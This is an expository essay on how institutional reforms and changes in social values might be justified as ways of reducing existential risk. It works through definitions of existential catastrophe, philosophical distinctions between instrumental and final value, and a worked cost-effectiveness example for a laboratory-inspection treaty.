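# Institutional reform and value change as means of reducing existential risk

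## The question and the terms it uses

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Some efforts to reduce it target a particular danger, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Others try to change how a society governs itself or what its members care about, in the hope that a wiser or better-governed society will cope with whatever dangers arise. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, mention several proposals of this second kind, including democratic reform, bodies that represent future generations, and attempts to widen the range of beings whose interests a society takes seriously. People also support such reforms for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. This raises the question of what someone must show to defend a reform as a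 way to make catastrophe less likely, and how that defence fits with the other reasons for it.

In an invented example, a parliament is debating a bill to create an independent commissioner for future generations. The commissioner would see draft laws early and could speak to the chamber about their effects on people not yet born, but would have no vote. Some jurisdictions already have a similar office. Three members support the bill. Ruth thinks the living owe future people a voice, Daniel thinks the office will make an existential catastrophe less likely, and Joan thinks both.

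Ruth is defending a moral claim. Barrett and Schmidt point out that future people cannot press their own interests through politics or markets, and Ruth must show why present people therefore owe them a hearing. She has to explain how people who do not yet exist can have a claim to one, and why a commissioner whom they did not choose and cannot dismiss provides it. Her case does not depend on predictions about catastrophes, so it would be no weaker if the commissioner left the odds of catastrophe unchanged.

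Daniel is making a causal claim, so he must show that catastrophe is less likely with the office than without it. He also needs some idea of how much less likely, because the money and parliamentary time could go to something else. He can remain agnostic about whether anyone owes the unborn a hearing. But if the office made catastrophe more likely, he would have to vote against it.

Joan has two reasons to vote for the bill, which may give her the strongest case, but she has to defend both, and they are hard to add together. Suppose a colleague asks her why the living owe future people a voice. If she answers that without one the living will gamble with their descendants' survival, her duty rests on the danger, and she has counted Daniel's reason twice. If she answers that shutting people out of decisions wrongs them whatever the outcome, she does have two reasons. But one is a change in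 a probability and the other is an obligation, and it is not obvious that an obligation can be measured in a way that lets anyone add it to a probability. She can still vote for the bill, since both reasons favour it. She would have trouble choosing between it and a rival bill, say for a pandemic laboratory, that lowered the risk further but gave nobody a voice.

### Existential catastrophe and extinction

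Extinction risk is the part of existential risk that concerns only extinction. The two terms are separate because humanity could survive and still permanently lose the good future it might have had. This would happen under a permanent global tyranny, if a regime took control of the whole world, kept most people in misery, and watched them so closely that nobody ever overthrew it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives other examples: a war or pandemic that permanently leaves the survivors at subsistence level, or climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support.

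Extinction risk and existential risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction this century is 2 per cent, the chance of a permanent tyranny is 3 per cent, and the two exclude each other. Existential risk from these sources is then 5 per cent. Now suppose a treaty gives a world authority sweeping police powers, which cuts the chance of extinction to 1 per cent but raises the chance of tyranny to 5 per cent. Extinction risk has halved, but existential risk has risen to 6 per cent. Daniel therefore has to be clear about which risk he expects the commissioner to reduce.

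Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so the worry about "human extinction" must be about dying out early. Greaves argues that if our descendants evolved into something else, or if other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience took our place and flourished, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. "Humanity" in these definitions is shorthand for intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

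Philosophers also disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. The best-known definitions, from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, refer to the loss of humanity's potential, but it is not clear what potential is. It might be the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this reading with the example of a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Because the best future is still possible, this reading implies that humanity has kept its potential and no existential catastrophe has occurred, which seems wrong.

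Her remedy is to use expected value, which *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines as the probability-weighted average of the values an option might result in. A measure with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, saves 100 lives in expectation, although it could never save exactly 100. In the dictatorship example, again with invented figures, suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime 5, and immediate painless extinction 0. If a free future was practically assured before the takeover, the expected value of the future was about 100. Afterwards it is 1 per cent of 100 plus 99 per cent of 5, or 5.95. The takeover counts as a catastrophe after all, because it removes about 94 per cent of the future's expected value.

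The definition of potential matters for anyone who wants to reform institutions. Suppose a safeguard would raise the chance of escape from 1 per cent to 20. The expected value of life after the takeover would rise from 5.95 to 24. If potential meant the best future still possible, the safeguard would have preserved none, because a 1 per cent chance already keeps that future open.

Greaves also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future *provided that humanity acts as well as it can*. She rejects this definition because humanity does not act that well in many of the scenarios that worry people, including tyranny. On her account, "potential", properly understood, is the same as expected value. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with immediate painless extinction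 as the zero point. The word "permanent" excludes vast but brief suffering.

An existential catastrophe could instead be defined by how much value an event actually destroys. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable alternative, but it has odd results. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across a road, the delay changes who is later born, and a century later one of those people founds a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. One could accept this result, since nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and no sensible policy would change. Greaves still inclines towards a definition based on probabilities, specifically those that an evaluator's evidence supports.

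That choice raises a further puzzle, which Greaves illustrates with a tyranny whose permanence is a secret. The population hopes for liberation, then discovers that it was never going to come. The discovery makes the future look far worse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over. So the test has to be what an event would itself bring about, not how bad things look once we learn of it. Greaves builds this into her definition with counterfactual imaging, which adjusts the probabilities as if the event happened, without treating it as evidence about its causes. Similarly, if the commissioner publishes a report showing that a class of laboratory is much more dangerous than anyone believed, everybody's estimate of existential risk goes up. But publishing it has not made the world more dangerous, so Daniel should not hold the higher estimate against her.

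Other writers might prefer objective chances. President Kennedy seems to have had these in mind when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves also takes this option seriously. Her difficulty is that chances depend on the level at which one describes the world, and it is unclear whether the right level is that of psychology, political science or something else.

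The definition also depends on what counts as "a large fraction". Greaves says that 90 per cent would do and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The choice matters for institutional reform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future would be worth 100 with some worldwide agreement and 10 without it, and that the chance of agreement is one half. The expected value is 55. If the agreement fails for good, the expected value falls to 10, a loss of about 82 per cent, even though everyone survives and nobody is worse off than the day before. This loss is an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold but not at the 90 per cent one. The threshold therefore determines whether a campaigner for the agreement is reducing existential risk or improving the future of a civilisation that would survive anyway. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023), a later version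 of the 2022 agenda, avoids the term "existential risk" for much this reason. Schmidt and Barrett find the line between existential risks short of extinction and changes in humanity's long-run trajectory too fuzzy, and a frequent source of confusion.

All of this assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. That follows easily if the value of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It follows less easily if all that matters is how particular people fare, or if preventing suffering has great priority, and some people think early human extinction would be good because of the harm humans do to other animals. Many who doubt that extinction would be bad would still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. They would need a different benchmark to say so, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

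### Institutions and social values

Barrett and Schmidt use the economist Douglass North's phrase and define institutions as the "rules of the game" that shape how people interact. Some of these rules are formal, such as laws and public bodies, and others are informal, such as norms and conventions. This definition is wider than the everyday sense of an institution as an organisation. In the later version, they instead describe institutions as social practices in which people's behaviour depends, according to rules, on the behaviour of others. The difference matters little here.

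The commissioner's office involves both formal and informal rules. A statute creates the post and entitles her to see draft laws. Custom determines whether ministers reply to her and whether ignoring her embarrasses them. Barrett and Schmidt note that formal rules often need informal ones, since people may obey a law only where social norms support it. Anyone who claims that the commissioner has an effect therefore has to say which customs the claim assumes.

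A social value is a moral attitude that enough people hold for it to affect what their society does. Concern for people who will live centuries from now would be one if it were common enough to change votes or budgets. Social values often accompany informal institutions, but a society can have the institution without the value. For example, legislators might observe a strict convention of thanking the commissioner for her advice without caring about future generations. Social values also differ from value in the sense of "expected value", which is a measure of how good an outcome is. A social value is a psychological and social fact, and it may be a bad one, such as contempt for foreigners where enough people share it.

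*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) lists better moral values and better decision-making by powerful institutions among the indirect ways of reducing existential risk. They are indirect because they have to change what later people and governments do before they can affect the risk.

### Longtermism and Maxipok

Much of the writing on such reforms comes from longtermists. William MacAskill's online post *'Longtermism'* (edited November 2021) informally defines longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is *a* key moral priority today, though perhaps one of several. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) also use this weak form to introduce their collection, *Essays on Longtermism*. Strong longtermism holds that making the long-term future go better is *the* key moral priority. A weak longtermist can hold that relieving present poverty matters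 just as much.

Greaves and MacAskill state the strong form more exactly. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting a surprisingly long time after the decision, for example a hundred years. This thesis is about how good the options are, and they argue separately for a matching thesis about what people ought to do.

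Both forms rest on the idea that future people count, that there may be very many of them, and that present actions can make a predictable difference to how they fare. One of Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious estimates is 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, which Barrett and Schmidt translate into 10,000 people for each person alive now. Neither form implies that reforming institutions is a good way to help future people. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for longtermism directly supports only a *minimal* version, on which certain decision-makers should put significantly more resources into the risks from technologies such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. An *expansive* version, on which there are many and varied ways to improve the far future, needs further argument. Schmidt and Barrett defend *institutional longtermism*, the view that we should often give significant weight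 to institutions' expected long-term effects when judging them. Ruth could accept this without giving up her reason for the bill, because "significant weight" leaves room for other moral considerations.

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His reason is how much a catastrophe would destroy. If 10<sup>14</sup> lives are at stake, lowering the probability of losing them by one in a million saves 100 million lives in expectation, and it is hard to think of an ordinary good deed that does as much good. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he first addressed this argument to people who rank outcomes by total welfare and go by expected value, telling them that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one,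 two, three and four". He later recommended Maxipok to anyone acting out of impersonal concern. The rule is controversial, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against it because a future without catastrophe can still be much better or much worse.

Daniel could support the commissioner without accepting any of this, because an existential catastrophe in the next few decades would kill or ruin people who are alive today. If he does adopt Maxipok, then insofar as he is pursuing the impartial good, he must judge her office only by how it changes the probability of catastrophe. Anything else she did for future people, such as sparing them a debt or a polluted river, would affect his ranking only if it also changed that probability.

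## Means, ends and parts: three ways a reform can relate to existential risk

Daniel wants the commissioner because he expects her office to reduce the risk, so he thinks the office has instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it causes. Ruth thinks the office has final value, the value a thing has for its own sake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a conversation to illustrate where instrumental value comes from. Someone asks why it is good to help people in need, and you answer that it is good for their needs to be met. Asked why that is good, you might answer that it brings them pleasure, and asked again, that it just is good for people to be pleased. Everything before the last answer is good because of what comes after it. Daniel's version might start with ministers who learn of dangers early and finish with a lower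 chance of catastrophe. Even that is probably not his last answer, since he presumably wants to avoid catastrophe for the sake of the people it would kill or ruin. But a lower chance of catastrophe is the end of his project in the everyday sense, the aim against which he measures each proposal.

The aim can also be to prevent something bad. If an aspirin stops a pain without causing anything good, some philosophers would still call it instrumentally good for what it prevents. Daniel needs this wider sense because the commissioner's greatest success would be preventing a catastrophe. He also has to consider her other effects. If her briefings averted a war but delayed a vaccine, some philosophers would call the office both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad. Others would call it good only if its effects were good taken together, which is the judgment Daniel needs when he votes.

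### Two distinctions in goodness

Philosophers used to contrast instrumental value with "intrinsic" value. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) argues that this conflates two distinctions. The first is between final goods, which people value for their own sakes, and instrumental goods, which they value for the sake of something else. The second is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has because of what it is like in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it has because of its relations to other things. According to Langton (2007), Korsgaard blames the neglect of these distinctions for a mess in moral philosophy.

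Korsgaard gives the example of a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, so the coat's value depends on facts outside it. Yet people who want a mink coat would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it among their life's ambitions, next to travel or peace of mind. Korsgaard concludes that they value the coat for its own sake, although its value is extrinsic.

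The commissioner's value is also extrinsic, because her office would be pointless if there were never going to be any future people. An opponent who infers that the office is merely a tool confuses extrinsic value with instrumental value. Ruth can reply that the hearing matters for its own sake, because the living make decisions that bind people who come later.

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, goes further and argues that the value a thing has for its own sake may sometimes depend partly on its instrumental value. His best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value the pen's continued existence as an end, though it is no longer needed, and that destroying it would make the world poorer. Without its history of use, it would probably have no such value. Suppose that a commissioner's warning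 once stopped parliament from licensing an experiment that would have killed everyone. A century later nobody needs her successors, but people keep the office open because of what it did. If Kagan is right, they may be valuing it for its own sake because it was useful.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), use similar examples, including a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, to defend the claim that some final values are not intrinsic. Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, thinks the examples fail. On Kagan's view, the pen has final value because it has instrumental value, and it has instrumental value because of the value of what it brought about. Tucker argues that if one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third. The pen's final value would then come from the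 value of something else, which final value is not supposed to do. Tucker makes the same argument against two other accounts, which define final value as what we should care about for its own sake or as what contributes directly to the value of the world. He thinks the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, which they have only for the people whose feelings they stir.

Kagan's defenders could reply that the pen's value depends only on its having been a means, however good or bad the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes roughly this possibility. But it is hard to believe of the pen, since a pen that had signed a law extending slavery would not seem precious in the same way. Tucker's objection therefore seems strong against the examples of the pen and the grateful citizens. It applies less directly to Ruth, because she does not base her case on anything the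 office has achieved.

Ruth may not be talking about goodness at all. Korsgaard's two distinctions concern the goodness that makes things worth choosing, which she separates from the justice of policies and institutions. Ruth could hold that it is unjust to shut the unborn out of decisions without claiming that a world with a commissioner contains more of something good. To describe her reason as final value, she would have to make the further claim, which many would accept, that it is good for its own sake that people get the hearing justice demands.

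### Being part of an end

A thing can also be part of an end without causing it, which makes it a constitutive part of that end. The slow movement of a symphony, for example, does not cause the symphony. Somebody who wants to hear the whole work wants to hear the slow movement, but not as an efficient way of bringing the symphony about. The encyclopedia entry suggests that being part of a whole may be one of several ways, besides being a means, that a thing can owe its value to something else.

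Ruth might want a society in which everyone affected by a law has a voice in making it. When a commissioner speaks for the unborn, that is part of having such a society, rather than a means of bringing one about later.

A part of a valuable whole can be worth little by itself. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought the awareness of a beautiful object was far more valuable than either the awareness or the object alone. Similarly, a commissioner for future generations might add almost nothing in a country that denied most living adults the vote, but might complete a valuable whole in a fairer country.

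Parts are also easy to count twice. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. If their values simply add up, the whole is worth 60. But the whole also contains three pairs, worth 30, 40 and 50, and adding those as well would give 180. Ruth would make the same mistake if she counted the fair society as one benefit and the commissioner's voice within it as another.

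A sign can be mistaken for a means. Good results from a medical test are welcome because they indicate health, but they do not produce it. Perhaps the countries that appoint commissioners were already careful about the future. The office would then be a sign of lower risk, and setting one up in a careless country might change nothing. That would be a problem for Daniel, who needs something that causes lower risk. Even if the office is not a means, it does not follow that it has final value, because it could be valuable as a sign. Tucker uses the dress to make this point, that value as a means and value as an end are not the only two kinds.

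### Three tests for the commissioner

We can ask three questions to find out how a supporter values the office. One is whether she would still want it if it had no effect on existential risk, perhaps because ministers ignored the commissioner whenever the stakes were that high. Ruth would and Daniel would not. Joan would still vote for the bill, but she would have one fewer reason to do so.

Neither answer is conclusive. A member who says "yes" might want the office even if it did nothing to prevent catastrophe because it also improved flood defences, which is another instrumental reason. To find out whether she thinks the office has final value, one would have to imagine that those benefits disappeared too. A "no" doesn't prove that the office is merely a means. Kagan thinks the pen has value for its own sake, yet he would probably also answer "no" about a pen that had never signed anything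 important.

One can also offer supporters a cheaper way to reduce risk by the same amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that the office costs 4 million a year and lowers the probability of existential catastrophe this century by one in a million. An alarm system in pathogen laboratories would lower it by the same amount for 1 million. Daniel should take the alarm and spend the other 3 million elsewhere. A mere means adds no value of its own, so he loses nothing by exchanging it. Ruth should refuse, because the alarm would not give anyone a voice.

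Her refusal resembles the refusal to take the parka and can be misread in the same way. If Daniel also refused, he might be denying that the effects were the same, because he doubted that the alarm would work as well or thought that a commissioner could help with unforeseen dangers. A member whose party founded the office might refuse out of affection for it, which Tucker would attribute to sentimental value.

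The remaining question is whether a supporter would want the office if existential risk were zero and would stay at zero with or without it. The second condition is needed because, if the commissioner were what kept the risk at zero, Daniel would have good reason to keep her, just as people keep a dam that has stopped a valley from flooding. If she made no difference to the risk, he would close the office and Ruth would keep it open.

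Asking whether someone would want the office if there were no risk can get a different answer from asking whether they would want it if it had no effect on risk. Suppose a fourth member, Miriam, believes that we owe a hearing to anyone whom our decisions place in mortal danger, even if the hearing changes nothing. (Courts hear defendants even when the evidence against them is overwhelming.) If the commissioner had no influence on the danger, Miriam would still want her, and would turn down the alarm. But if nobody were in danger, she would see no need for the office. Someone who asked only about zero risk would wrongly conclude that she values it as a means. For her, the hearing matters only on the condition that the danger exists, but it then matters for its own sake. Korsgaard's distinctions allow for this, since a final good can depend on facts outside it.

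The tests show how people value the office, but not that it deserves to be valued that way. Tucker accuses Korsgaard, Kagan and the others of moving too quickly from what people value to what is valuable, and the same caution applies to Ruth. Her answers show that she values the hearing for its own sake, but she still has to argue that she is right to.

### A constitution that rules out permanent tyranny

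The commissioner could at most influence whether a catastrophe happens. A harder case is a constitution that makes permanent tyranny impossible by dividing power so that no ruler can become irremovable. Suppose, as before, that the chance of extinction is 2 per cent and the chance of permanent tyranny is 3 per cent. The constitution replaces the chance of tyranny with an equal chance of free societies that escape catastrophe, and leaves the chance of extinction at 2 per cent. Existential risk therefore falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent.

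For someone whose end is avoiding extinction, the constitution has so far achieved nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Max-PS for a similar policy, maximising the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. A person with this aim could want the constitution only as a means to survival, for example because people in free countries expose dangerous experiments sooner. If it proved a bad means, because divided powers slowed the response to an engineered virus and raised extinction risk to 2.5 per cent, this person should oppose it. Someone concerned with existential risk as a whole should still support it, since that risk would have fallen from 5 per cent to 2.5.

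For the second person, avoiding existential catastrophe consists in avoiding extinction, permanent tyranny, and whatever else the definition covers, so preventing the tyranny is part of the end. The question about cutting the causal link doesn't work here. We can easily imagine a commissioner whose warnings have no effect on laboratory accidents, but it is much harder to imagine a constitution that prevents a permanent tyranny without preventing an existential catastrophe, because the tyranny is one. The total risk could stay the same only if some other catastrophe became more likely.

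The constitution's text, courts and election timetable are still means to something that is part of the end, not parts of the end themselves. If a less burdensome arrangement made permanent tyranny equally impossible, someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should accept it. But "the constitution" could also mean the practice of removing rulers under rules that people actually follow. A society that keeps up this practice is arguably free to that extent, which would make the practice part of the end too.

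The answer also depends on where an existential catastrophe begins. Some people might say that a takeover only causes the catastrophe, which is the centuries of misery that follow. Preventing the takeover would then be a means of preventing the catastrophe. On Greaves's account, the takeover is itself the catastrophe. She considers a requirement that only what belongs to an event itself can make it a catastrophe. This works fairly well for the Boxing Day tsunami, which we call a catastrophe partly because we count the deaths as part of it. She rejects the requirement for existential catastrophes because most of the loss is spread across the whole future, so even the standard examples would fail to qualify.

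*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a contrasting example of a dictator who holds power for ten years, uses that time to find ways of staying for twenty more, and then acquires an artificial intelligence capable enough to keep him in power indefinitely. The first ten years are not permanent, so they are not yet an existential catastrophe, but they make one more likely. Preventing them is therefore a means of reducing existential risk on either definition.

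The choice of definition changes what a campaigner for the constitution has to prove. If she wants to prevent extinction, she needs evidence that freedom helps people survive. If she wants to prevent existential catastrophe, she doesn't need that evidence, but she has to show that the constitution would hold and that a permanent tyranny would be bad enough to count as a catastrophe of this kind. She would be wrong to use the danger of pandemics to show how large the risk is and then use the tyranny to show that the constitution lowers it, because the constitution might do nothing about pandemics.

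### A lock-in of bad values

A constitution that permanently excluded tyranny would itself be a lock-in, meaning entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi suggest that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) might enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the originals. The same abilities could also let it enforce a bad constitution indefinitely.

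Suppose that humanity survives in comfort, but nearly everyone comes to believe that the suffering of some sentient beings does not matter, and they permanently entrench this belief. Whether preventing this lock-in is part of the end depends on how the end is defined and how much value the lock-in destroys. The table below shows how preventing the lock-in relates to each end. It uses invented values, with the future worth 100 without the lock-in and 0 if humanity goes extinct.

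| Value of the future after the lock-in | End: avoiding extinction | End: avoiding a loss of at least 50 per cent | End: avoiding a loss of at least 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | At most a means | At most a means | At most a means |
| 40 | At most a means | Part of the end | At most a means |
| 5 | At most a means | Part of the end | Part of the end |

"At most a means" leaves open whether the prevention has any effect on the end. It might, if people who despised some sentient beings were also more willing to fight a war that could kill everyone, but someone would have to show that they are.

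Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. By that standard, the lock-in that leaves the future worth 95 is clearly not an existential catastrophe, and the one that leaves it worth 40 probably isn't. Preventing either lock-in could still be extremely valuable, because the loss would last as long as civilisation did. If the neglected beings suffered enough, the future could be worth less than 0, and someone whose only end was avoiding extinction would be preserving a future worse than none at all.

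This case also complicates Daniel's position, because he wanted to make a causal claim and leave the moral argument to Ruth. He can mostly do that if he is trying to prevent extinction, since people with very different values can agree on whether anyone is alive. But if he wants to prevent a lock-in of bad values, he has to say which values are bad and how much is lost when they become permanent. That requires a view about what makes a future good, though he can still be agnostic about whether anyone owes the unborn a hearing.

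### Justification and motive

A member's motive for voting for the commissioner need not match the justification for her office. The prime minister might back the bill only because a small party demanded it in return for its votes, but Daniel's justification still holds if the office would make catastrophe less likely. A sincere wish to save humanity would not justify an office that had no effect. If every member voted as Ruth does, to give future people a voice, the office could still lower the risk, and that would be a reason to have it even if nobody had noticed.

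A motive can still affect what a reform achieves. A prime minister who wanted only the small party's votes may cut the commissioner's budget once he has them, so Daniel should expect less from the office. Whether it is wrong to promote an institution while concealing one's purpose is a separate moral question.

A reform can have both final and instrumental value, as health does when people value it for itself and because it lets them work. Joan's two reasons depend on different features of the office. The commissioner gives future people a hearing by speaking in the chamber, but she may reduce the risk mainly by seeing draft laws early. An amendment could therefore serve one reason at the expense of the other. If it made the commissioner advise ministers in private and stopped her from addressing the chamber, ministers might be franker with her and the risk might fall further. Daniel would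 then vote for the amendment and Ruth against it. Joan would have to decide how much of the hearing she was willing to give up for the extra safety.

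## What an instrumental justification has to show

Joan can trade some of the hearing for some extra safety, but Daniel has only the safety to offer. To defend the commissioner, or any other reform, as a means of reducing existential risk, he needs six premises:

1. Lowering existential risk is very valuable.
2. The reform, once adopted, lowers the risk on balance.
3. The effort he puts in makes adoption more likely.
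4. The effect lasts through the dangerous period.
5. No other use of the same resources would do better.
6. The means is permissible.

A reform could substantially reduce existential risk and still be a mistake to pursue, because the money would do more good elsewhere or the campaign would wrong somebody.

### How a reason for an end becomes a reason for a means

None of the premises is that the reform is necessary. If it were, the inference from end to means would be simple. When a patient will die without an operation, anyone with reason to save her has reason to operate. But a commissioner would at best help humanity survive. Nobody can plausibly claim that humanity will perish without one, or that appointing one would guarantee its survival.

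The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that we can have a reason to take a means that helps achieve an end, even if that means isn't necessary. On his "facilitative principle", someone with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would facilitate it, but not more than one. For example, a traveller with a train to catch has a reason to take the bus and a reason to take a taxi, though she needs neither in particular. Once she is in the taxi, the bus is no use to her. Niko Kolodny defends a related principle that allows for uncertainty. There is a reason to take a means if it has some probability of helping, and its strength depends on the strength of the reason for the end and the probability of helping.

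Raz's limit of one plan suits an end that a single plan can achieve completely. But a commissioner might remove a small part of existential risk and a laboratory alarm might remove another, so Daniel would have reason to want both.

Kolodny's principle makes it easy to have some reason for a reform, because almost any proposal might help. By the same principle, Daniel has a reason against the commissioner if she might make catastrophe more likely. Describing how she could avert a disaster therefore does little to support his case. He has to say how likely she is to help, how much she would help, and how that compares with the probable harm.

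### A worked example

Suppose Daniel can put $10 million into a campaign for a treaty that would create an international inspectorate for high-risk laboratories. (The figures here are invented.) The campaign raises the treaty's chance of adoption by five percentage points. If governments adopt it, it has a 30 per cent chance of working, which would cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. It also has a 10 per cent chance of backfiring, perhaps because governments move their experiments to secret sites, and this would add 0.05 percentage points. Otherwise it does nothing. Either effect has a 50 per cent chance of lasting long enough to matter.

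The expected benefit of an adopted treaty is 30 per cent of 0.1, or 0.03 percentage points. The expected harm is 10 per cent of 0.05, or 0.005 points. The net benefit is therefore 0.025 points, or 0.0125 after allowing for the chance that the effect does not last. The campaign raises the chance of adoption by five points, so it contributes a twentieth of the 0.0125, or 0.000625 points. The campaign costs $10 million, so Daniel is paying $160 million for each hundredth of a percentage point.

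The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Net cut in risk (percentage points) | Cost per hundredth of a point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000625 | $160 million |
| Campaign adds 1 point to the chance of adoption, not 5 | 0.000125 | $800 million |
| Effects last with probability 10 per cent, not 50 | 0.000125 | $800 million |
| Treaty backfires with probability 30 per cent | 0.000375 | $267 million |
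| Treaty backfires with probability 60 per cent | 0 | No amount would buy it |
| Treaty backfires with probability 70 per cent | −0.000125 | Risk rises |

A weak campaign or a short-lived effect makes the benefit smaller and more expensive to achieve, but backfire can turn it into a harm. At a 60 per cent chance of backfire, the expected harm equals the expected benefit. Above that, a more successful campaign does more expected harm.

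The figures can be multiplied only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Governments may weaken the treaty before signing it, so the chance that it works *given that they adopt it* may be well below the chance that the original draft would have worked. Good and bad effects may also differ in how long they last. An inspectorate that backfired might always last, because the people who had captured it would defend it, while a useful one still lasted only half the time. In that case, a 30 per cent chance of backfire would be enough to cancel the benefit.

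### Whether lowering the risk is so valuable

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* begins with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. The survivors of the first war could rebuild. Parfit thought the deaths of the last 1 per cent made the greater difference, because they would also prevent everything that later generations might have done.

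That reasoning assumes that what later generations do will be good on the whole. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* considers the possibility that it will not be, but concludes that preventing extinction is still good in expectation. Someone more pessimistic about the future could reject that conclusion. Daniel has a partial answer if he is also trying to prevent permanent misery.

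Daniel can also make the case without counting future people. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting the risk by 0.000625 percentage points saves an expected 50,000 or so of the eight billion people now alive, at about $200 each. The best public health programmes save a life for about $3,000. The comparison is too favourable to the treaty, since Daniel made up the treaty's figures and the health figure comes from a charity evaluator. But it shows that the value of the end is unlikely to be the weak point of the justification.

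### Whether the reform lowers risk on balance

A reform that makes people more capable can also make them better able to do harm. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, examines this problem in scientific institutions. He imagines a philanthropist who pays to make them more effective, for example by testing how funding agencies choose projects. If the grants succeed, people become richer and healthier sooner, but the discoveries that would let small groups engineer deadly viruses may also come sooner.

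Clancy introduces his model with a parent who can delay science by one year. Their child will otherwise be born just as the dangerous period begins. The extra year of danger gives the child an added probability *d* of dying, and if the child dies there will be no grandchild either. If each life is worth *U*, the year of science costs 2*dU*. Its benefits take decades to arrive, so only the grandchild enjoys them, as a proportional gain *x* from higher income and *y* from better health. The parent should let science proceed if

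2*dU* < (*x* + *y*)*U*, or *d* < (*x* + *y*)/2.

With *x* at 0.125 per cent and *y* at 0.261 per cent, the break-even danger is about 0.2 per cent a year.

In the full model, Clancy covers the whole world population, discounts the future because it is hard to predict, and assumes that research takes 74 years to benefit the average person. The break-even figure falls slightly, to between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year. He compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated such risks. He infers an added yearly risk of death of 0.0385 per cent from the experts' answers and 0.0021 per cent from the superforecasters'. Both are well below the break-even figure, so in this model the benefits of faster science outweigh the added risk.

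The result is much less secure if an engineered virus could end civilisation. An extra year of danger then also adds an expected loss of roughly the yearly probability of extinction multiplied by the value of everything that would have come after the present era. In the version of the model with more realistic health assumptions, a year of science is worth only about 0.02 or 0.03 years of the world's present welfare. At the yearly extinction risk of 0.00016 per cent implied by the superforecasters' answers, faster science stops being worthwhile if the later future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare. At the 0.023 per cent implied by the experts' answers, the limit is 95 years. A simpler version of the model gives limits of about 91,000 and 472 years.

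Those limits are low by longtermist standards. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives equals about 900,000 years of the present world population, if those lives are about as long and as good as ours. Anyone who accepts that figure and thinks most of those lives will come after the present era should conclude from this model that faster science has greater expected harms than benefits, even on the superforecasters' figures.

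Daniel faces an even stricter test, because for him greater wealth and health cannot make up for an increase in risk. Better scientific institutions bring the danger forward, so they pass his test only if they also make each dangerous year safer. Clancy calculates that a programme which advances science by a year must also cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent. He assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the present era ends, so the danger lasts about fifty years on average, and starting it a year earlier adds about a fiftieth to its length. For comparison, he estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality risk by about 0.26 per cent.

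Clancy nevertheless favours faster science. He gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being nearer the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, so that slowing science would achieve nothing. He also sees an even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner, just as medical research turned quickly to AIDS and Covid-19. Together these estimates leave about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concedes that the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, and he declines to settle the matter by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. The forecasts date from 2022, and he expects advances in AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

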